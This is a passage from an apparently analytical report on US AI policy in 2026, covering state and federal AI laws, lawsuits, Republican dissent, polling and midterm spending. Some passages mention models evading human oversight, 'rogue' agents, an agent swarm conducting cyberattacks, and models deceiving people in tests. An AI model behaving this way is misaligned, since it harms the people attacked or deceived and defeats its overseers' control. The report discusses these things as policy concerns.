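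No judge has ruled on these arguments. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause because the legislature might soon replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. A magistrate judge granted it on 27 April. The replacement passed the state House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, as LawFuel records, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Companies must instead tell consumers when an automated system has materially influenced an important decision about them.

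The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado, though its lawsuit may be only part of the reason. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs (2026), attributes the rewrite partly to outside pressure. LexBlog notes that efforts to amend the law began before Trump's order. Polis had invited changes when he signed the original act in 2024, and legislators postponed it in August 2025. The lawsuit probably sped up changes that were already under way, so Colorado is weak evidence that federal lawsuits can pressure other states into repealing their laws.

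As of 20 November, the new law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado may not be able to punish violations then, because the order by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also covers it. The order gives xAI 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and it protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to two weeks after the court rules on that request. Colorado held a hearing on draft rules on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would arrive only shortly before the law took effect.

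Minnesota has defended its law more successfully so far. Its ban on AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of people into fake nudes, took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI had sued five days earlier on free speech grounds, and the Justice Department supported the company, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September the court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question. xAI appealed the same day.

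Neither case concerns frontier models, but either could matter for state laws on those models if a higher court used it to limit, on First Amendment grounds, what states may require of AI companies.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

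SB 53 lets a developer train a model of any size, but a company that crosses its threshold has to write documents and report problems. That threshold is a hundred times the level above which the MIRI draft would ban training. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have come closer to an off switch by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

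California has since gone beyond disclosure. In 2026 it became the first state to certify independent organisations that check AI companies' safety claims, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei called for slower development, Newsom told state agencies to recommend new safety plans. Mills expects the plans to include reports of "loss-of-control incidents", a danger Trump had just called a hoax, and the use of outside evaluators.

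Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, also on frontier safety, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. Illinois has a frontier safety law, and Connecticut's broad AI law, enacted in June 2026, also covers frontier models. Six months after the December order, the Associated Press reported that states were regulating AI more (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, ABC News, 2026), so if the order was meant to discourage them, it has largely failed.

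State attorneys general also want federal action. On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Three weeks later, eight states sued OpenAI. Trump carried all eight in 2024, so this isn't only a Democratic cause. Bernard and Hendrix note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that many of the accusations resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. Attorneys general who sue over harm to children may have no view about superintelligence.

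### The House proposals of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI.

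In return, the federal government would regulate the leading developers directly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks that address, among other risks, a model used inside the company getting around human oversight. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face an audit twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also write some existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

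Much of the draft looks like SB 53 on a national scale. It has the same revenue threshold and also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The draft is the best evidence that state laws can prepare the way for federal ones, since they gave Congress a working model to copy.

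The draft presents a difficult trade-off for someone who wants a halt. It would suspend the kind of state law that bears on a halt, and if it passed in early 2027, the suspension would last into 2030. But regular federal audits of the leading developers would help a future halt more than the state laws the draft displaced, because a halt would need national inspectors with legal powers, which a state could not have supplied.

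Safety groups opposed the exchange anyway. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it gave too little protection to justify overriding state laws. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In October 2026 the country still had no federal AI law.

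House plans put forward in November 2026 would make federal rules a minimum, leaving states free to keep or pass stronger laws. This would avoid the objection that defeated the moratorium, but it would also give companies less reason to support the law, because they would still face different rules in different states. The Congress elected that month will have to choose between this approach and overriding state laws.

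The difficulty of passing legislation in Congress has protected state AI laws, but it would also make a halt hard to enact. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and opponents have many chances to remove a provision from a larger bill. State laws remained in force whenever Congress failed to agree on preemption. A halt would require Congress to pass something new, and AI development would continue if it failed to agree. The 99 Senate votes against a moratorium on state AI laws therefore don't show that a halt could get close to 60.

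### A lawsuit that asks for a freeze

On 12 November 2026, the consumer organisation Public Citizen and other advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models, the Associated Press reported in Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). The groups are using state law to seek something close to a domestic halt. They allege that the companies cannot prevent their systems from causing catastrophic harm and are violating California law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). Their case relies on the state's rules against unfair business practices and cites statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

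Days later California's attorney general sued OpenAI separately, calling the company a public nuisance. He accused it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

The groups' lawsuit is unlikely to produce a lasting halt. A judge would have to stop several of the world's most valuable companies from doing research because of a disaster that has not happened, and higher courts would review the decision quickly. Even a complete victory would not bind Chinese developers. The lawsuit could still force the companies to hand over internal documents about risk.

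It also shows why it is hard to write a preemption law without gaps. A general law against unfair business practices does not "specifically" regulate AI development, so the Obernolte–Trahan draft probably wouldn't preempt it. If a California judge ordered even a brief freeze, Congress would face strong pressure to override it. Members would then have to vote on whether AI development should stop, which they have not had to do in any of the preemption votes.

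## Republican opposition to the federal policy

Some of the most persistent opponents of Trump's AI policy are Republicans. They include a senator from Missouri, the governor of Florida, state legislators across the country and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. A later president who wanted a halt would need the support of people like them, because no party since the 1960s has held the two thirds of Senate seats needed to approve a treaty. But most of these Republicans want rules for AI companies and have never asked for a halt.

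### Republicans in Congress

Josh Hawley of Missouri is the most active Republican critic in the Senate. In a June 2026 essay quoted in *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026), he argued that the country could not leave decisions about AI to venture capitalists and engineers in Palo Alto. He wrote about working people, human dignity and communities that feel burdened by the industry's ambitions.

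In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026). On 30 September he chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, where the witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project. Hawley also announced a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking cover both, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, were already pressing for a vote on an older bill to set up a federal programme to assess advanced AI systems. They wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender's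 *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

Hawley's "populist push" has exposed a split with Trump, according to a Politico report cited in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Few Republican senators have sided with Hawley. At Hawley's own hearing, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa mostly talked about staying ahead of China. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, rejected Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, but he wanted the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to make some of them law later, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

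Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee did more than Hawley to defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. She negotiated the late compromise with Cruz, abandoned it because it gave children and musicians too little protection, and then proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium. But by December 2025 she was promoting the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a bill to write Trump's single national rulebook into law together with protections for children and artists. She shared the president's aim of a national standard but opposed preempting state laws without such protections in return.

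In the House, Nathaniel Moran of Texas has sponsored a bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, to require a "kill switch" in frontier models. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down.

Distrust of technology companies motivates many of these critics, but it can also make them doubt the warnings about extinction, which often come from the same companies. A senator who thinks OpenAI misleads parents about its chatbots has no special reason to believe what it says about superintelligence. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) describes growing scepticism among Republican lawmakers about why industry leaders are giving these warnings.

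### Bannon and Greene

Bannon has a large audience among Trump's supporters, though he has no vote in Congress. On 15 September 2026, the day after Trump called the danger a hoax, Bannon appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington that also featured Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. According to Barrett (2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*), both men consider unchecked AI dangerous and think Washington is too slow to rein it in. The next morning, National Public Radio broadcast an interview in which Bannon explained why he wants AI development slowed (Inskeep 2026, *Steve Bannon shares why he think AI development needs to be slowed*).

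His objections are partly economic and partly religious. He attacks technology billionaires on behalf of workers, and his programme has an editor for transhumanism, the project of remaking human beings through technology. In October 2025 he signed a statement organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed it.

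Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, voted for the budget bill that contained the moratorium in May 2025. She later said she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no had she known. She objected to taking power from the states when nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. She resigned from Congress in January 2026 after falling out with Trump, mostly over other matters.

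### Governors

In June 2025, Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, organised a letter from 17 Republican governors opposing the moratorium on state AI laws. The governors defended state authority and existing state protections.

In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI "Bill of Rights" that would give parents control over their children's use of companion chatbots and require companies to tell customers when they are talking to a machine. The state Senate passed it, but Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the state House, refused to take it up because Trump wanted the federal government in charge. DeSantis replied that the federal government was not acting (Levy 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*). He still wanted controls in September, after Trump had dismissed the need for them (Turner 2026, *Trump says he’s the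 only ‘guardrail’ needed for AI data centers*). DeSantis leaves office in January 2027.

Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Trump backed to succeed DeSantis as governor of Florida, broke with the president in June over who should regulate AI (Latin Times, *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI*, 2026). Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI the same day. In September he proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products help people commit crimes (FOX 35 Orlando, *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*, 2026).

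Governor Spencer Cox of Utah also wants states to regulate AI, but he did not object to companies developing models, even while defending his state against the White House in February 2026. "It's one thing if we're fighting China, and you're developing your model," he said, but selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state" was another, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

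### The Utah bill

In 2025 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, wrote a letter opposing the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Republican leaders in the Utah House also signed it. Fiefia had managed a team at Google that helped companies use an early AI model, and he came away thinking that technology companies cared more about profit than people (FOX 13 News, *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*).

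In 2026 he introduced House Bill 286, and Michael McKell sponsored it in the Senate. The bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), would require developers of frontier models to publish plans for public safety and child protection, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and report safety incidents to the state's AI office. It would also protect whistleblowers and set civil penalties. Like California's SB 53, it would let companies train models of any size.

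A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286, an AI transparency bill, in January. On 12 February the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader in the state Senate. It called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but gave no legal argument and suggested no amendment. Axios first reported the memo in *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026). McKell said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked.

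The federal government cannot veto a state bill, so the memo could only stop this one if Utah's own Republicans acted on it. Casey Snider, the House majority leader, moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means setting it aside, and the House never held a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood some of the administration's concerns. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay, a child safety campaigner, blamed the memo for the bill's failure. She is probably right, though KUER reports that the bill had been stuck since the start of February, so the White House may have stopped a bill that was already in some trouble.

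The House passed a second Fiefia bill while HB 286 was still pending. The second bill would require companion chatbots to remind children every hour that they are not talking to a human, and would bar content that promotes suicide or self-harm. Cabrera (2026), in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, attributes the difference to Republican leaders in Utah being willing to regulate how companies use AI, but not how they develop it, because they fear that developers would leave the country. Fiefia himself assured the committee that HB 286 would not affect development.

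Fiefia then ran for the state Senate against Dan McCay, a Republican incumbent who was glad that HB 286 had failed. McCay said that the bill would have driven AI companies out of Utah, and that fire, the wheel, cars and the internet had not ruined society either (AP, *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI*, 2026). Fiefia won the June primary by 7,038 votes to 3,088, or 69.5% to 30.5% (State of Utah, *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass*, 2026).

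Fiefia's win shows that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and win easily in a conservative district. It is weaker evidence that he won because of AI. McCay blamed high prices and voters' bad mood in *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (Salt Lake Tribune, 2026). A political scientist quoted in *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (Ballard, 2026) pointed to the state flag and Fiefia's popularity.

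### Laws in other Republican states

Republican legislators elsewhere also objected to the pressure on Utah. On 3 March, 51 of them from 22 states wrote to Trump asking the White House to stop blocking state AI laws. They opened the letter by praising the AI Action Plan and American leadership in AI, then cited deepfakes, manipulative design and the spread of data centres, and defended "mitigating risks at leading AI labs" (Blessing, Stadthagen, Bliss and colleagues, *State Lawmaker Letter Let States Legislate on AI*, 2026). Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, said of waiting for Washington, "I'm sorry. It just takes too long" (Michigan Public, *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026).

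Republican-controlled Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed laws in 2026 on how chatbots may interact with people, especially children. Utah required developers to embed data in digital content to show whether AI made or altered it. The four states acted despite the president's general warning to states, but the White House had already said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers. Legislators who passed chatbot rules therefore risked much less than Fiefia did with HB 286.

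When the White House objected, Republican legislatures usually backed down. The administration's resistance stalled AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri, AP reports, as well as the ones in Utah and Florida. Democratic legislatures passed the frontier safety laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. But the Illinois bill, which requires independent audits of frontier developers, passed almost unanimously with Republican votes, which gives supporters of regulation reason for hope.

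### From rules for companies to a halt

The dissenters differ a great deal in how far they would go.

| Republican | Strongest measure backed | Would it limit how capable AI may become? |
|---|---|---|
| Bannon | Ban on developing superintelligence until it has scientific and public support | Yes |
| Moran | Kill switches, and government orders to shut a model down | No, though it could stop a dangerous model |
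| Hawley | Federal testing, and liability for reckless design | No, though the tests could support a later limit |
| Tillis | Rules written by industry, some of them later made law | No |
| Fiefia | Published safety plans and incident reports | No |
| DeSantis | Parental controls and disclosure for chatbots | No |

Only Bannon has endorsed something close to a halt, and he holds no office. Hawley's position is less clear. As introduced in 2025, his bill with Blumenthal would also have the Energy Department draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence. But in his June essay he called AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill". Alignment pessimists fear a system that does not behave like a tool, while someone who shares Hawley's view will tend to ask who controls AI rather than whether anyone should build it.

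The dissenters' grievances also call for different remedies. A halt would do little for a parent whose child is already attached to a chatbot, because today's chatbots would stay on sale. It would do more for workers who expect better models to take their jobs, and it might ease the strain on power supplies by reducing the need for new data centres. Defenders of state authority would find a halt hard to support, because it would give federal officials and foreign inspectors far more power over AI than Trump's December order claimed. Bannon's religious objection supports a halt most directly, since he objects to the creation of superhuman machines, whoever owns them.

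Some Republicans who favour regulation also say they want to win the AI race with China. Chris Stewart, a former congressman from Utah, co-founded a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. He wants the government to test models before release, but he also insists that beating China is important, according to Deseret News (2026). In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the usual Republican argument against stronger measures, saying that companies could slow down if they wished but that a moratorium on development would make the country lose its edge over China.

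### Whether the dissent would help a later president

Republican opposition could help bring about a halt because even a president with a Democratic majority in the Senate would probably need some Republican votes there to pass a law on AI. Hawley, Moran and Fiefia have already made it respectable for a conservative to say that AI companies are dangerous and that the government should act. If a serious accident happened, other Republicans could change their minds and take the same position without seeming to join the Democrats. A Republican could also run for president in 2028 on Bannon's position.

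However, the faction has a poor record of standing up to the president. It held firm in Congress in 2025, when opponents of preemption had safety in numbers, but mostly gave way in the states, where the White House could single out one bill and its sponsor. But many of those who gave way were deferring to Trump himself, and that reason weakens when he leaves office, so on this point the evidence favours the temporary reading.

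Hostility to China is likely to last longer, and several dissenters are more hostile to China than Trump is. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has turned against Trump's AI policy, told KUER that selling NVIDIA chips to China was a far greater security risk than Fiefia's bill. In January 2025 Hawley introduced a bill to ban Americans from helping China develop AI. It would be hard to persuade him to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

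Hawley is also willing to be the only senator voting against a treaty, as he was in 2022 when the Senate approved admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO. He thought the United States should concentrate on China instead. He might view a treaty that constrained China differently, but it would have to constrain the United States equally.

Republican dissenters would therefore be more useful to a president seeking emergency powers at home than to one seeking an agreement with China. After a disaster, they might quickly pass a shutdown law like Moran's but then reject the deal with China that a lasting halt would need.

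## Public opinion and the 2026 midterm elections

Few Republicans in Congress oppose Trump's AI policy, but majorities of voters in both parties think AI is developing too fast. In November 2026, voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. These results do not show that voters want a halt or that the new Congress could impose one.

### The pace of AI and trust in its makers

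In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question, and 64% chose "too quickly" (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Between the two polls, the government forced two models off the market, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks, and the heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown. The overall share barely changed, so more warnings of the same kind might not change it either.

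Several pollsters have published results by party. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in a survey for *The Economist*. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked about priorities in the days after Trump refused a slowdown. A Tavern Research poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, reported by Common Dreams, asked 2,257 likely voters in late 2025 whether they trusted AI companies.

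| Poll | Position | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 29 May to 1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September 2026 | AI in the US is developing too quickly | 76% | – | 54% |
| *Trump and AI*, 15 to 16 September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Tavern Research, late 2025 | AI companies will "adequately prioritize safety" | 8% | 9% | 18% |

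The share of Republicans worried about the pace of AI was 12 points lower in the September poll than in the early summer one. The two pollsters use different methods, so the gap may mean little, but some Republicans could plausibly have been following the president, who had just called the danger a hoax. Many were not following him closely on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his work as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. A later Republican president could probably lead many of these voters towards limits on AI as easily as away from them.

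Distrust of AI companies does not necessarily mean support for government control. According to *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, but 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it. A halt would give that government far more power over AI than it has now. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more.

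### Slowing, pausing and banning

In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, similarly found that a majority preferred safety measures to both an outright ban and a hands-off policy. The institute favours regulation, so it had no obvious reason to understate support for restrictions.

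Support looks much higher when pollsters attach a condition to a pause. In September the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to pause AI development until guardrails were in place and to ban superintelligence completely. More than two thirds agreed, according to Common Dreams. "Until guardrails are in place" could mean a few months or several decades, and a voter who imagines months has not endorsed the kind of halt MIRI proposes.

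The most detailed survey on superintelligence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute. The pollsters questioned 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. They first defined "superhuman AI" as AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also told respondents that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks.

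After this briefing, just under two thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. But nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both policies. People seem to approve of almost any restraint when asked about it on its own, so the figure for a pause probably overstates how many would choose a pause over ordinary regulation.

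A more informative question made people pick one position on superhuman AI. Thirty percent said nobody should ever develop it, and about a third said developers should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe. Alignment pessimists think that confirmation is a long way off, in which case the second group's condition would require a halt. These people might not stick to it through years without better AI. The 64% who took one of these two positions had roughly the same political make-up as the whole sample, while the 16% who wanted development to go ahead leaned Republican.

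### China and the order of priorities

Trump's argument about China is less persuasive to voters than it is in Washington. In December 2025, Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research stated the trade-off more explicitly to 2,702 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still preferred stricter regulation when the choice might give China the lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the September AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with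 China.

Both the Fox News and Change Research questions were about the United States being cautious with AI while China continued developing it. An agreement that stopped China too might be more popular, because it would remove the main drawback. But it might lose support once voters learned that Chinese inspectors would visit American data centres.

Voters also care more about other issues than about AI. In May 2026, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), but they did not have to rank AI against other issues. When pollsters asked likely voters for their top issue in July, 28% named threats to democracy, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% healthcare, which left 16% for everything else, according to *Opposition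 to data centers growing* (Emerson College Polling, 2026). A president can therefore refuse a slowdown that most people want and lose few votes, as long as those people care more about prices or immigration.

### Money and results in the midterms

The industry's money went mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. Its main rival, Public First, supports safety rules and has Anthropic's backing.

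The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign finance records summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

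After that, Leading the Future became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. About 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general election races, so November tested the influence of the industry's money much less than the primaries had.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives details as of the morning after the election. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat despite nearly $4.1 million in AI money for her opponent. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million on the losing Republican in Michigan's Senate race and $810,000 on Susan Collins, who lost her seat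 in Maine. In Kansas, where a Democrat also won, the group paid for an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it.

The safety side had mixed results. Public First spent $600,000 against a Colorado Republican who lost his House seat, but the Republican it had backed in an Alabama primary lost in November.

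The results show that industry money could not save candidates in a bad year for their party, but not that anyone lost a seat because they opposed AI regulation. Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White's total of $250 million combines AI and cryptocurrency money, and the largest sum in any race, more than $64 million in Ohio, was crypto money. Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, so Republicans were losing for reasons that went far beyond AI.

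Anger about data centres had a clearer effect. Chow (2026) writes in the *Time* article *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that it helped Democrats win key races. But Smith (2026) points out in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign, even though technology shares fell sharply after the vote. Voters who object to a data centre near their homes may also have no opinion about superintelligence.

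### What the new Congress can and cannot do

From January, Democrats will chair the committees in both houses. They can hold hearings, summon officials and company executives, and subpoena documents. One obvious target is the framework for reviewing new models, which the White House has refused to release. Trump could claim executive privilege and fight a subpoena in court for months, but AI companies would have fewer grounds for withholding their own risk assessments. Hearings cannot stop a training run, but they could produce a public record of the danger for whoever becomes president in 2029.

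Congress can also use its control of federal spending. It could bar the Justice Department from spending money on lawsuits against state AI laws, or pay for more testers at CAISI. In 1992 it used a spending bill to suspend nuclear tests for nine months, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill although he opposed the suspension. But those tests depended on federal money, whereas frontier AI is funded mostly by private investors, so Congress would have to ban training runs outright to stop the companies.

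Congress could attach a ban to a bill that the president finds hard to reject, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, objecting that it did not repeal a law protecting social media companies, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Those majorities were voting for military pay and weapons. A limit on AI training in the same bill would probably split them, and its opponents in the Senate could try to remove it long before the bill reached the president.

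A ban passed as a standalone bill would face Trump's veto. Overriding it would take two thirds of the votes in each house, including 67 in the Senate if every senator voted, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

Congress cannot negotiate with China. It can urge the president to open talks, and it can fund research on inspections, but it has more often acted to prevent cooperation. Since 2011, for example, it has barred NASA from spending money on joint projects with China without special approval.

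The Democratic majority is therefore more useful for preparing a halt than for imposing one before January 2029. A federal law requiring audits, incident reports and access for inspectors would give the next president part of the "off switch" that MIRI describes. Trump might sign such a law if it also overrode state AI laws, which he has long wanted to do.

### Bills to restrict frontier AI

The strongest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. When Sanders announced it on 3 September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

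*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause all "advanced" AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The act would also make it US policy to seek agreements with other countries against superintelligence.

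The Casar-Sanders bill comes closer to a halt than anything else in Congress, and it may be stricter than its title suggests. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or help design weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some current models already deceive people in tests. But a limit based on abilities is hard to apply before training, which is why Scher and colleagues chose a cap on computing operations instead.

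Other bills would affect frontier development much less. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez also want to pause the building of new data centres and ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Common Dreams describes a bipartisan bill on AI agents that relies on voluntary guidelines.

| Bill | Sponsors | Effect on frontier development | Status |
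|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI | Unveiled 23 September 2026; not law |
| Data centre moratorium | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Slows growth in compute; no limit on models | Not law |
| Kill switch bill | Moran (Republican), Lieu (Democrat) | Government could order a model shut down | Not law |
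| AI evaluation bill | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Federal testing; options for managing superintelligence | Sponsors seeking a vote |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents | Introduced September 2026; not law |

Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If Democrats win a majority, their committee chairs could then give the superintelligence ban a hearing, but some potential supporters have reservations. Casar acknowledged that some people object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who has called for a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach".

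### The likely candidates for 2028

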